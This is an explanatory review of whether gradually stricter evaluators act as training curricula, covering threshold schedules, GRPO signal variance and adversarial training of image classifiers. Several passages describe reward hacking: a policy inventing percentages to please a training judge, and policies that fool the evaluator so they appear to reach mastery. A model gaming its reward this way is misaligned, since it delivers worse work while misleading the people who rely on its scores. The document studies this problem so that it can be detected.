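# Whether evaluators that grow stricter over training act as curricula and improve robustness

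## What is a stricter evaluator, and what counts as robustness?

A language model is learning to write essays. It produces drafts, an automatic judge scores them, and training makes drafts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In week one the judge passes an essay that has an introduction and a conclusion but a wandering argument, and in week ten it fails the same essay.

In much of machine learning, an *evaluator* scores the model while it trains. The evaluator can be an attack on the model's inputs, an opponent in a game, a second model that predicts human preferences, or a set of software tests. The model in training is called the *policy*, because engineers treat it as a rule for choosing outputs or actions. A *strictness schedule* sets when and how the evaluator becomes harder to satisfy. People who adopt such schedules usually hope for two results, either of which can occur without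 the other. The first is that the policy will make more progress if it can meet the early demands. The second is that a policy that has satisfied a series of increasingly strict evaluators will also perform well under one it did not train against.

### Three ways to become stricter

The judge in week ten could have failed the essay for quite different reasons.

An evaluator that has grown stricter may have raised its pass mark while keeping the same goal. Ma, Du and colleagues (2025), in *One RL to See Them All*, did this with a model that draws boxes around objects in pictures. They measured the overlap between the model's box and the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match, and gave no reward for overlap below a threshold. The threshold was 0.85 for the first 10 percent of training, 0.95 for the next 15 percent, and 0.99 after that. This kind of strictness is simple because a result that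 meets a tight accuracy requirement also meets every looser one. Fournier, Chetouani and colleagues (2018) point this out in *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained a simulated arm to reach a target.

Or the judge may have kept its standards and searched harder for violations. A reader who looks for the one paragraph where the argument fails will reject more essays than one who skims. In image classification, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats weak and strong attacks as worse and better attempts to find the most damaging change to a picture within a permitted limit. A stronger attacker finds more failures, but the definition of a failure stays the same as long as the limit does. If the engineer also raises the limit, the model has to withstand changes that the original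 goal did not include.

The remaining possibility is that the judge changed its criteria. For example, it might score only structure in week one, but also score the accuracy of sources by week ten. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short fiction this way. They added a criterion every 100 training steps. The newest criterion got half the total weight, and the earlier ones shared the other half equally. Their judge was a frozen copy of the starting model, so its skill stayed fixed while the criteria for a good story changed. Fixing a criterion that rewarded the wrong thing also counts as changing the criteria.

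Raising the pass mark or strengthening the search can leave the goal unchanged, while new criteria change it. A box that passes at 0.99 would have passed at 0.85, but the best possible essay under the week-one criteria may be a poor one under the week-ten criteria. Measuring whether the policy improved across a change in criteria therefore requires a standard outside the sequence of evaluators. Developers who retrain a learned judge on new examples may be making all three changes at once without knowing how much of each they are making.

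### The training methods

*Curriculum learning* means ordering training from easier to harder to reach a goal faster or better than by training on it directly. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Chen and Zhu, 2020) traces the formal definition to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in 2009. They defined a curriculum as a sequence of re-weightings of the training examples in which variety grows, no example ever loses weight, and the last step is the full target set. Later authors broadened the definition, and the widest version includes any sequence of training criteria, even if the objective changes. That version makes every strictness schedule a curriculum by definition, so the narrower sense is the useful one for testing whether stricter evaluators act as curricula. The survey's answer to whether ordering helps is "yes, but not always", and it cites work in which the best order ran from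 hard to easy.

The label "curriculum" is also applied to evaluators that change. In *co-evolution*, the policy and its evaluator each change in response to the other. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) does this by replacing its evaluator with harsher ones as it searches for better agents. It reports a "curriculum-like" effect in which each replacement permanently re-ranked the archive of agents, while the best lineage survived. The re-ranking shows that the new evaluator redirected the search, but not that the milder evaluators had to come first.

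When a policy does well under a tightening evaluator, the order from easy to hard is only one possible explanation. The policy may benefit from any change in the target, or the later evaluator may just be better and might have done as well from the start. Two studies ran comparisons that help separate these explanations. Ma and colleagues fixed the threshold at its final value of 0.99 throughout training, and this version learned much more slowly than the staged one. Fournier and colleagues trained one arm always at the strictest accuracy, another at four accuracies in random order, and a third mostly at whichever accuracy its success rate was changing fastest, which ended up running from loose to tight. In that small task, variety accounted for part of the gain, since the random arm clearly beat the always-strict one, and order added more, since the ordered arm did better still.

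*Adversarial training* means training a model on inputs that an attacker has chosen to make it fail. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with a minimum on the outside and a maximum on the inside:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For a picture *x* with correct label *y*, the attacker adds whichever change δ in the permitted set *S* makes the loss *L* (the size of the model's error) largest. 𝔼 averages this worst-case loss over pictures drawn from the data. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make that average as small as possible. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) lists many experiments on small colour photographs in which *S* lets each colour value change by at most 8 steps out of 255, which people can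 hardly see.

If the loss is small for every change in *S*, no permitted attack can succeed, but this doesn't guarantee anything about changes outside *S*. A real attacker only approximates the maximum in the formula, so a low measured loss may mean that the model is robust to changes in *S* or that the attacker missed a change that produces a high loss.

In *self-play*, the opponent is a current or past copy of the policy itself, so it improves as the policy does. *MetaStrategy* (2026), a ranking system in which a language model proposes strategies for a program to execute, uses a similar method. Early in training, its policies sent nearly identical settings for unrelated requests, which could still score well with the learned evaluator. After each round, *MetaStrategy* therefore froze the policy's most frequent strategies and added them to the pool of competitors. The next policy had to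 beat those strategies, so it could no longer win by rediscovering them.

In *reinforcement learning from a reward*, the policy produces outputs, receives a score for each, and shifts towards those that scored well. The score may come from a *reward model* trained to predict which outputs people prefer, a judge applying a *rubric* (a list of criteria), or a mechanical check such as a unit test. In GRPO, a common method, the policy writes several answers to one prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each of these scores stands in for something developers want but cannot measure directly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the true objective and the score the "proxy gap", and connects it to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The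 paper also warns that an evaluator and a policy that keep adapting to each other can develop shared blind spots. As a precaution, developers can check that a changed evaluator is still accurate by testing it on a *ground-truth anchor*, a fixed set of examples with known answers.

### Fitting the evaluator instead of the task

Suppose the essay judge gives credit for using evidence, but in practice it credits any sentence with a percentage in it. A second judge that isn't used in training reads the same essays. The figures are invented.

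| Week | Training judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 50 |
| 4 | 70 | 60 |
| 7 | 82 | 58 |
| 10 | 91 | 52 |

Up to week four, the policy is learning to support its claims, and both scores rise. After that, it earns reward more easily with made-up percentages than with real ones, because the training judge rewards them even though the second judge marks them down. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, or *overoptimisation* when they want to emphasise the point where true quality falls while the training score keeps rising.

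*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias, and noise. Hacking occurs when training increases the bias. The essays gained 36 points with the training judge. If the second judge tracks quality well, 2 of those points come from quality and 34 from bias.

The size of the gap between two judges' scores proves little, since the second judge may simply be harsher. The direction of each score matters more, because a fixed bias moves a judge's whole curve up or down and cannot make one curve fall while the other rises, as *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues. The paper reports this divergence in a model trained on medical questions, where the training judge's score climbed to 72% while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then declined. Changes in the second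 judge's own errors as the policy's outputs change could also cause such a divergence, so the researchers also looked at which criteria the training judge was over-crediting.

Raising the judge's pass mark to 95 would have produced more invented percentages in the essays. It would have helped if the judge had checked each figure, or if a new criterion had required a source for every figure.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) shows that more careful judging helps, but only up to a point. The researchers trained models on medical and science questions, some with a weak judge and some with a strong one, and looked at the criteria that each model had newly learned to satisfy according to its judge. In medicine, under the weak judge, the share of these new credits that all three members of an outside panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%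 over training. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The panel then compared the strongly judged medical model with the model before training. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain and very little to things it should avoid, and applying the rubric more carefully does not correct that omission.

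### Tests that tell robustness from overfitting

*Robustness* means maintaining performance under attacks, opponents or conditions that training did not use. A system can score high with the training evaluator without being robust, so evidence of robustness has to come from tests outside training.

The easiest check is a *held-out evaluator*, a judge, attack or test that had no part in training and serves only to measure the result. It should differ in kind from the training evaluator, since a similar one is likely to have the same weaknesses. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of judges from three different model families, who agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. They still don't treat the panel as ground truth, because all the judges involved might share a blind spot. Yang and colleagues graded their models every 20 steps, so they could see quality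 peak and then fall; a single grade at the end would have missed the peak. But frequent grading carries a risk, because a developer who keeps whichever of fifty saved versions scores best with the held-out judge has begun to select for whatever that judge favors.

A held-out attack is a weaker test if its makers designed it for a different defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) asks for an *adaptive attack*, one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it, and subject only to the agreed limits on what an attacker may do. The paper compares this final attack to scoring a model on its test data. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker must start again with knowledge of the new one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls survival of non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient", and of very limited use as evidence.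 *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) designs attacks to suit each of thirteen defences. It accepts that many of the defences' techniques may have merit, but argues that a claim of robustness needs the support of a strong adaptive evaluation.

Measured robustness also depends on how the results of different attacks are combined. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends using the most effective attack for each image. If three attacks each fool a model on a different fifth of the images, the model looks 80% robust when each attack is reported separately. But an attacker who can choose among them succeeds on three fifths of the images, so the model's robustness to the three attacks together is 40%.

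An adaptive attacker still stays within the agreed limits, but real inputs may fall outside them. A classifier trained against tiny changes of colour may be given a rotated or blurred picture, and the set *S* in the formula covers neither. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) states that adding adversarial examples to the training data gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack. Testing a model on kinds of attack it has not seen is the only direct way to find out how far its resistance extends, and a good result on one new kind does not guarantee a good result on another.

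Essays, stories and advice have no answer key, so the last resort for evaluating them is human judgement. Motwani and colleagues had people compare stories from their trained model with stories from the model they started with, and people preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. This is better evidence than any score from the frozen judge, because the readers took no part in training. However, people, like reward models, are swayed by an authoritative tone and neat formatting, and a casual reader will not catch an invented percentage. The comparison also doesn't show whether adding the criteria one by one had anything to do with the preference. Testing that would require showing the same readers stories from a model trained in the same way but with the whole rubric from the first step.

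## Why would raising the difficulty gradually help a model learn?

In a 1951 *Scientific American* article, the psychologist B. F. Skinner explained how to teach a dog to hold its head high. The trainer picks a horizontal line on the far wall and gives the dog food whenever its head rises above the line. Once the dog does this more often, the trainer picks a slightly higher line. If the trainer gave food only when the dog stretched to its full height, the dog might never earn any. Psychologists call this gradual method *shaping*, which *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* describes as selectively rewarding successive approximations to a target response.

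According to Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping*, Skinner had shaped a pigeon to bowl in 1943 but had probably never trained a dog this way when he published the advice. *Look* magazine then brought him a Dalmatian called Agnes and asked him to make her run up a wall, which took him twenty minutes. Skinner had put stripes on the wall to judge the height of her jumps. Peterson suspects the stripes also helped Agnes by giving her something to jump at, and he notes that Dalmatians are keen jumpers anyway. The demonstration shows that a rising standard can work quickly, but with one dog and no comparison, we can't tell how much the standard contributed.

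Skinner raised the difficulty by changing the evaluator rather than the task, but machine learning researchers have mostly done it by changing the examples and keeping the evaluator fixed.

### A series of smoothed problems

*Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) cites Skinner's shaping as a precedent and proposes a reason it might work for neural networks. A network's error can be pictured as a landscape, where each position is a setting of the parameters and the height is the error. Training moves downhill and may stop in a shallow dip far above the deepest valley. Blurring the landscape removes the small dips and leaves the broad valleys.

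Bengio and colleagues write the training objective as $C_\lambda(\theta)$, where θ stands for the parameters and λ runs from 0 to 1. $C_0$ is a heavily smoothed version of the problem, and $C_1$ is the real one. Training first finds a minimum of $C_0$, then gradually increases λ while keeping θ at a minimum of $C_\lambda$. This is called a continuation method, and it isn't guaranteed to find the lowest minimum of $C_1$. They hypothesize that starting with easy examples smooths the objective in this way.

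In one of their experiments, a network learned to sort small grey images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The curriculum began with only squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then switched to the full range of shapes. Over 20 random starting points, the networks did best when they trained on the easy shapes for 128 passes through the data, half of the maximum. These networks had also seen more examples in total, so the researchers trained others on both sets mixed together. Those did clearly worse than the best curriculum, and about as well as one that switched after 16 passes. The benefit was smaller when the researchers trained a model to predict the next word and enlarged its vocabulary in steps. The average logarithm of the correct word's rank, where lower is better, was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without it.

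A later analysis, *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks* (2019), finds that a curriculum can make the optimization landscape steeper without moving its lowest point. Ideally, a strictness schedule would work the same way, with a lenient start speeding up learning without changing what the policy finally learns. But the analysis assumes a fixed goal, and new criteria would move the lowest point.

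### How much a policy can learn from passes and failures

With a pass/fail evaluator, the obstacle to learning is often a flat reward landscape rather than a poor local optimum. If every answer fails, all answers get the same score, so the scores don't show which changes would improve the model.

Suppose an answer to some prompt passes with probability *p*, and that a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0. The average reward is then *p*. GRPO measures each answer against the average, so a pass counts for 1 − *p* and a failure for −*p*. To find the typical strength of this signal, square both values and weight each by how often it occurs:

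$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variance of a pass-or-fail reward peaks at 0.25 when half the answers pass and falls to zero when all of them pass or all of them fail. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) proves, under certain assumptions, that one training step can improve the policy by at most this variance times another factor. *Prompt replay* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler approximation. Because this is only an upper limit, the improvement must be small when the variance is low, but it can also be small when the variance is high.

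The usual version of GRPO also divides each answer's score by the group's standard deviation. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) gives the total size of the update for a group of *G* answers as $2G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where *p* here is the share of the group that passed. For eight answers, the total is 8 if four pass and 5.3 if only one does. With this version, a pass rate of exactly one half matters much less than having at least one pass and one failure.

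How often a group of answers to the same prompt contains both passes and failures depends on the pass mark. Suppose a policy writes eight independent answers to each prompt, and their quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the pass mark is 3, each answer has a 0.135% chance of passing, and only about 1% of groups contain a pass. If the pass mark is 0.5, each answer has a 31% chance of passing, and about 95% of groups contain both passes and failures.

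Now let training raise the average quality while the spread stays the same. The share of groups with both passes and failures changes like this:

| Average quality | Pass mark at 0.5 | Pass mark at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 1% |
| 1 | 95% | 17% |
| 2 | 42% | 75% |
| 3 | 5% | 99% |

The lenient mark is excellent at first but nearly useless by the end, when almost every answer passes. The strict mark becomes useful only after the policy has improved, which would happen very slowly under the strict mark alone. A developer with only these two marks should switch from the lenient one to the strict one when the average reaches 1.75, where each gives a mixed result in 59% of groups. A mark that always stays 0.5 above the average would give a mixed result in 95% of groups throughout.

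*R1-Code-Interpreter* (2025) argues against starting with a strict evaluator and training for longer. GRPO often includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. When nearly all prompts are too hard or too easy, the reward signal almost disappears and the penalty dominates, so further steps pull the policy back towards the starting model. This argument holds completely only when the pass rate is exactly zero. In the example, about 11 groups in every 1,000 would contain a pass under the strict mark, and a developer with enough computing power might get training started from those. If the mark were 5 instead of 3, only about one group in 436,000 would contain a pass.

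The argument for gradually raising the pass mark also assumes that the judge only passes or fails each answer. If a judge instead scores essays out of 100, eight bad essays will usually get eight different scores, and GRPO can reinforce the least bad. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis from pass/fail to normally distributed scores and find that the variance of the scores again measures how much there is to learn. A judge that gives numerical scores therefore stops teaching the model only when it gives all the answers about the same score. Making such a judge harsher by subtracting 20 points from every essay changes nothing in GRPO, because the group's average drops by 20 too.

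### Does the order itself matter?

The variance argument shows why a policy needs tasks within its reach. It doesn't show that those tasks have to come in a particular order. A staged run can beat an ordinary one for several reasons, and each of these controls removes at least one of them:

| Control | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Strict from the start | Did the policy need the easier stages at all? |
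| All levels mixed | Did the easier stages have to come first, or was it enough to include them? |
| Stages in random order | Would any changing sequence have done as well? |
| Stages in reverse | Does the direction matter? |
| Equal compute | Did the staged run get more updates, more sampled answers or more tuning? |

Most studies run one or two of these controls. Ma and colleagues ran one that was strict from the start, with the threshold fixed at 0.99. Training progressed slowly under it, which fits the variance argument. This control doesn't show whether a random mixture of thresholds would have done as well as the rising one.

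Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, compared ways of ordering training data across more than 25,000 image classifiers. They ranked the images by difficulty, started training on a small subset and added the rest according to one of 180 schedules. For each schedule, they trained some networks on the easiest images first, some on the hardest first, and some in random order. None of the three orders did significantly better than ordinary shuffled training when networks were trained for a normal length of time.

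Many of the 180 timetables beat the average ordinary run, but with that many to choose from, some were bound to. The advantage disappeared when Wu and colleagues compared the timetables with the best of an equal number of ordinary runs. A developer who tries twenty strictness schedules and compares the best one with a single unscheduled run gives the schedules the same unfair advantage of extra attempts.

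Easiest-first training helped when the researchers cut training from 17,600 steps to 1,760 or 352, but hardest-first training did not. At 352 steps, adding images in random order also beat ordinary training, so part of the gain came from starting with a small set of images, whatever their difficulty. Easiest-first training also won by a wide margin when between 20% and 80% of the images had wrong labels. But under the best timetables with 20% and 60% of labels wrong, the model never trained on the mislabelled images. In those cases the curriculum worked as a filter, which is poor support for a strictness schedule, because such a schedule ends on its hardest standard.

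Results are similar for language models trained on problems with checkable answers. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) used invented arithmetic problems and logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. They could set the difficulty exactly, for example by the number of steps in the solution. They trained models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on the easier levels and tested them on harder ones, comparing shuffled training with four schedules that included easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy orders. Every run got the same number of updates. They found no consistent advantage for any order, whether they used GRPO, PPO (another reinforcement learning method) or fine-tuning on worked solutions. One small Llama model, for instance, solved 3% of arithmetic problems with 11 or more steps before training, 27% after shuffled GRPO and 28%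 after the curriculum. They did not test whether ordering speeds up learning, or whether a schedule that adapts to the model would do better.

One explanation for these null results is that shuffled training already contains a curriculum. Wu and colleagues found that image classifiers learn images in much the same order from run to run, even when the images are shown in random order. In a shuffled set of problems, nearly all the training signal comes from the easy ones at first, then mostly from harder ones as the policy improves enough to solve them. If that is right, ordering should matter most when there are no easy problems to start from. A very strict evaluator can create that situation by failing the policy on every prompt. The studies that vary the problems may therefore understate how much gradually raising the pass mark can help, though none of them tests this.

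Other experiments do report large effects. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) compared a designed sequence of six training environments with random sequences of the same length. The designed sequence reached a 100% success rate, while the random ones averaged at most 63%. But sorting the random sequences from simple to complex raised their success rate only slightly, so the choice of environments evidently mattered more than their order.

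*Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026) used the six parts of the game's first level as the curriculum. Agents won 94.7% of the time with the parts in their original order, 89.0% on average with the parts shuffled, and 48.5% with them reversed. Results for the reversed order varied enormously, and 4 of 10 runs failed almost completely. Each arrangement is also a separate level with its own win rate, so the reversed level may just be harder to finish. The fairly small gap between original and shuffled is more useful for judging whether a careful order is worth the effort.

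*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) also found that reversing the order did harm. It trained a small language model on the same texts, sorted by a linguistic score in ascending or descending order. Descending order lowered the model's accuracy and removed the advantage that ascending order had shown late in training. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) trained models to write code for neural networks. Random order matched the curriculum's best score at most stages but was less reliable. At one point in a randomly ordered run, none of the model's 15 attempts worked, which never happened with the curriculum. A developer who can't repeat a failed run might want a curriculum for that reason alone.

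In many of these comparisons, the examples labelled "easy" may not be easy for the model. In *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage compared common measures of difficulty, such as sentence length and word rarity, with what is hard for language models to learn. The correlations were close to zero on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers have still reported successful curricula based on such measures. Toborek and colleagues conclude that those gains must come partly from something else, such as the way a schedule changes the mix of examples during training.

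### When to raise the difficulty

The simplest schedule raises the difficulty at preset points in training. Ma and colleagues raised their thresholds after fixed fractions of training, and Bengio and colleagues admit that they set their own pace arbitrarily. Such a schedule doesn't adjust to the policy's progress. If the policy improves faster than the developer expected, it spends time on tasks it has already mastered, and if it improves more slowly, the tasks become too hard.

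Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, measured how quickly a planned curriculum goes out of date. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and repeatedly tested it on the same 1,495 problems. The ranking from easy to hard stayed fairly stable, but only 56 of the 270 problems that were of medium difficulty at the start still were at the end. In a separate run that followed a fixed easy-to-hard list, the model solved 56% of the problems scheduled for after step 5,500, compared with 40% in the initial test.

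A mastery schedule raises the difficulty only once the model performs well enough at the current level. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained a model on a word task that began with three-letter words and added a letter whenever performance passed 70% over 20 training steps. The model learned faster and finished with a higher reward than one that saw all word lengths mixed from the start. This is one of the clearer successes against a mixed control. Mordig and colleagues reported a null result, but they moved their models on after a fixed number of passes, regardless of performance. The tasks and models also differed, so the mastery rule may not explain why the results differ.

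Raising the difficulty only when the policy shows mastery carries a risk that raising it at fixed times does not. If the developer measures mastery with the training evaluator, a policy that has learned to fool the evaluator will look ready for the next level of difficulty. Measuring mastery on a separate set of problems with known answers is safer. Training can also stall if the policy never reaches the mastery threshold.

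The difficulty can also adjust at every training step. Bae and colleagues had their policy write 16 answers to each maths problem and kept only the problems that it solved at an intermediate rate, adding more until the batch was full. The batches became harder over training even though no one had programmed them to, and copies of the model from before and after training both had lower pass rates on the later batches than on the earlier ones. Keeping problems with pass rates between 30% and 70% raised the average score on five maths benchmarks from 26.3, with ordinary GRPO, to 30.1. Fixed schedules based on difficulty ratings made before training reached 26.7 and 27.8. An adversary that searches for tasks at the edge of the policy's ability can adjust difficulty in a similar way.

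The size of that gain calls for some caution. Dropping only the problems that the policy always failed lowered the average to 24.9, and dropping only those it always solved lowered it to 24.2, whereas dropping both raised it to 27.3. Removing either kind should not hurt, because neither gives a learning signal. Bae and colleagues think that a balance of successes and failures matters, but differences of two points may also be due to chance. The method also uses extra compute, because the policy has to answer problems that the filter then discards. The narrowest filter, 40% to 60%, needed the fewest updates to overtake ordinary GRPO but so many extra answers that training took longer overall. An equal-compute comparison has to count those answers as well as the updates.

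If a pass rate near one half gives the strongest signal, a policy might learn best by training only on problems it solves about half the time. Li and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, with eight answers per problem and three random seeds. One version always used problems for which the current policy got 3 to 5 answers correct. A staged version started with easier problems, then moved to those with 3 to 5 correct answers, then 2 to 4, and finally 1 to 3. It followed a mastery schedule, moving to the next stage when accuracy on a separate set of problems stopped improving.

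| Training | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.6444 |
| Fixed easy-to-hard list | 0.6522 |
| Always medium (3 to 5 correct) | 0.6449 |
| Staged, up to 2 to 4 correct | 0.6591 |
| Staged, after 100 more updates at 1 to 3 correct | 0.6405 |

The staged version beat constant medium difficulty with every seed, by between 1 and 2.1 percentage points. The comparison favoured the medium version, because Li and colleagues reported its best test score at any point in training but chose the staged version's stopping point without looking at test scores. So medium difficulty gave the strongest signal at each step but did not produce the best final model. The fixed list also beat constant medium difficulty, even though the list's ratings were outdated.

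That is decent evidence for the staged procedure as a whole, which is how Li and colleagues say it should be read. It isn't evidence that the order of the stages matters, because no run trained on the 2-to-4 band from the beginning. Perhaps slightly harder problems are better for this model, and it could have skipped the earlier stages.

The cause of the drop in the last band is also uncertain. The problems may have become too hard, or the model may have trained for so long that it would have got worse in either band. Before moving on from the 2-to-4 band, each run trained there for another 100 updates to check that it had stopped improving, and Li and colleagues then discarded those updates. During this extra training, accuracy on the separate problems for that band fell by 9 and 12 points with two of the three seeds. The corresponding falls in the hardest band were between 5 and 7 points.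 Testing a model that stayed in the 2-to-4 band for those 100 updates would show how much of the drop was due to the harder problems.

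## Do image classifiers become more robust when attacks strengthen step by step?

In image classification, an engineer can make the evaluator stricter by strengthening the attack without changing the images or their correct labels. This makes the effect of a strictness schedule easier to isolate than in experiments that reorder maths problems. Researchers also attack one another's finished models, sometimes years later and with better methods, so they have had time to find any errors in the early claims.

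Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and let the attack change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255, the usual limit. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered pictures that a model classifies correctly, and *robust accuracy* is the share it classifies correctly under attack. A schedule can raise one without raising the other.

### How the attack works

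The usual attack is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues used for adversarial training. It starts from the original picture, or from a random point within the permitted limit, and calculates whether a small increase in each colour value would raise or lower the model's error. It then moves every value by the same small amount in the harmful direction. If a value has gone past the limit, the attack puts it back at the edge. Then it recalculates and repeats:

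$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y))\big)$$

Here $x^k$ is the picture after *k* steps, α is the step size, and Π brings the picture back within the permitted range. If the limit is 8, the step size is 2, and a colour value starts at 100, then a harmful direction that is always up takes the value to 108 after four steps, where it stays. But the other values are changing too, so the harmful direction may reverse along the way, and the value then moves back down. This is why many small steps usually do more damage than a single jump of 8, an older attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

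PGD becomes stronger with more steps, which improve its search, or with a higher perturbation limit, which makes the classifier's goal harder. Training that gradually raises the limit to 8 ends with the same goal as training at 8 throughout.

### Adding steps to the attack

In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) suspected that ordinary adversarial training overfits because it uses a strong attack from the start. They trained the model first on clean pictures, then on pictures attacked using PGD with one step, then two, up to seven on CIFAR-10 and ten on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. After each pass through the data, they tested the model on separate pictures with every attack strength used so far. When the share of pictures it classified correctly under all of these attacks had not improved for ten passes, they restored the best version of the model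 and added a step.

On CIFAR-10, the new method's reported robust accuracy was 69.27%, compared with 46.18% for ordinary adversarial training. On SVHN, the figures were 75.66% and 40.38%. An image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack in a set that included PGD with up to 100 steps. The two SVHN figures come from different networks, but on the network where ordinary adversarial training scored 40.38%, the new method reached 74.58%.

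The rising number of steps did not produce these gains by itself. By Cai and colleagues' own account, the basic version saved training time but did not increase robustness. They therefore made two additions. They mixed weaker attacks into every batch of training pictures, and they rounded each colour value to one of 16 levels before the model processed it, which is called *quantisation*. Their results for one network, DenseNet-161, show how much depended on the rounding:

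| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Full-strength attack throughout | 46.18% | 40.38% |
| Full-strength attack, with rounding | 47.04% | 61.86% |
| Rising steps | 41.40% | 0.01% |
| Rising steps, with mixing | 1.20% | 0.25% |
| Rising steps, with rounding | 61.25% | 67.79% |
| Mixing and rounding, no rising steps | 35.33% | 41.88% |
| All three | 69.27% | 74.58% |

Mixing was meant to prevent forgetting. On SVHN, another network resisted six-step attacks almost perfectly after training on seven-step attacks, but its accuracy against them was below 10% after training on nine-step attacks. Mixing did help against the attacks used in training. On CIFAR-10, it raised the share of pictures classified correctly under every attack of up to seven steps from 63.85% to 73.05%. But the same model classified only 1.20% correctly under the full set of attacks, so it had learned to resist almost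 nothing except PGD with seven steps or fewer.

The last two rows of the table compare a rising schedule with a mixture of all the attack strengths, and the rising schedule scores more than 30 points higher. This gap depends on the rounding, so it is not strong evidence that the order matters. Without rounding, the rising schedule did worse than full strength throughout. Rounding CIFAR-10 colour values to 16 levels removes many of the attacker's options, because a change of at most 8 can only leave a value at its level or move it to a neighbouring one. But rounding also removes the smooth slope that PGD follows, so PGD may miss damaging changes that still exist (*gradient masking*). Cai and colleagues knew that other researchers had easily broken rounding when it was the only defence.

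A later test was much less favourable. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained a larger network, a WideResNet, with a gradually increasing number of steps. Under 20-step PGD, it classified 46.06% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, against 45.8% for ordinary adversarial training. Under C&W, an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner with a different objective, it scored 42.28% against 46.8%. It also lost about ten points of clean accuracy. The test didn't use the original model, and the description of the method mentions the rising steps but not the rounding. The result agrees with Cai and colleagues' own finding that more steps alone don't help. Their 69.27% is best read as an early result that depended on a preprocessing trick.

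### Letting the attack's progress set the pace

The number of steps is a crude measure of an attack's strength. Seven steps may find a very damaging change to one picture and overshoot on another. Wang and colleagues proposed measuring how much further the attack could still go, with a quantity they call the *first-order stationary condition*:

$$c(x^k)=\epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_1-\langle x^k-x^0,\;g\rangle$$

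Here *g* is the gradient at the current picture, $x^0$ is the original picture, and ε is the limit. The first term estimates the largest increase in error that any permitted change could cause, assuming the gradient stays the same. The second term estimates how much of that increase the current change has achieved. For example, if a picture has two colour values with gradients of 3 and −1, and the limit is 8, the best change would raise the first value by 8 and lower the second by 8, for an estimated increase of 32. If the attack has raised the first by 8 but lowered the second by only 4, it has achieved 28, so *c* is 4. When *c* is zero, the attack can't find an improvement from its current position, though a different starting point might lead to a change that increases the error more.

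Wang and colleagues noticed that PGD reached low values of *c* very easily early in training, and they suspected that the model was overfitting to these strong attacks. When they replaced PGD with the weaker FGSM for the first 20 of 120 passes, the final model was more robust. In their full method, *Dynamic Adversarial Training*, the attack on each picture stops once *c* falls below a threshold, which decreases steadily from 0.5 at the start of training to zero by pass 100. The perturbation limit stays at 8 throughout.

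On a small network, dynamic training raised clean accuracy from 66.31% to 72.17%. Robust accuracy rose less, from 40.02% to 42.40% under 20-step PGD and from 36.33% to 37.26% under C&W. Wang and colleagues also report a gain of about six points against attacks built on a different model, but this reflects the gain in clean accuracy, because those attacks hardly worked. Under one of them, accuracy was 65.80% with ordinary training and 72.15% with dynamic training, almost the same as without an attack.

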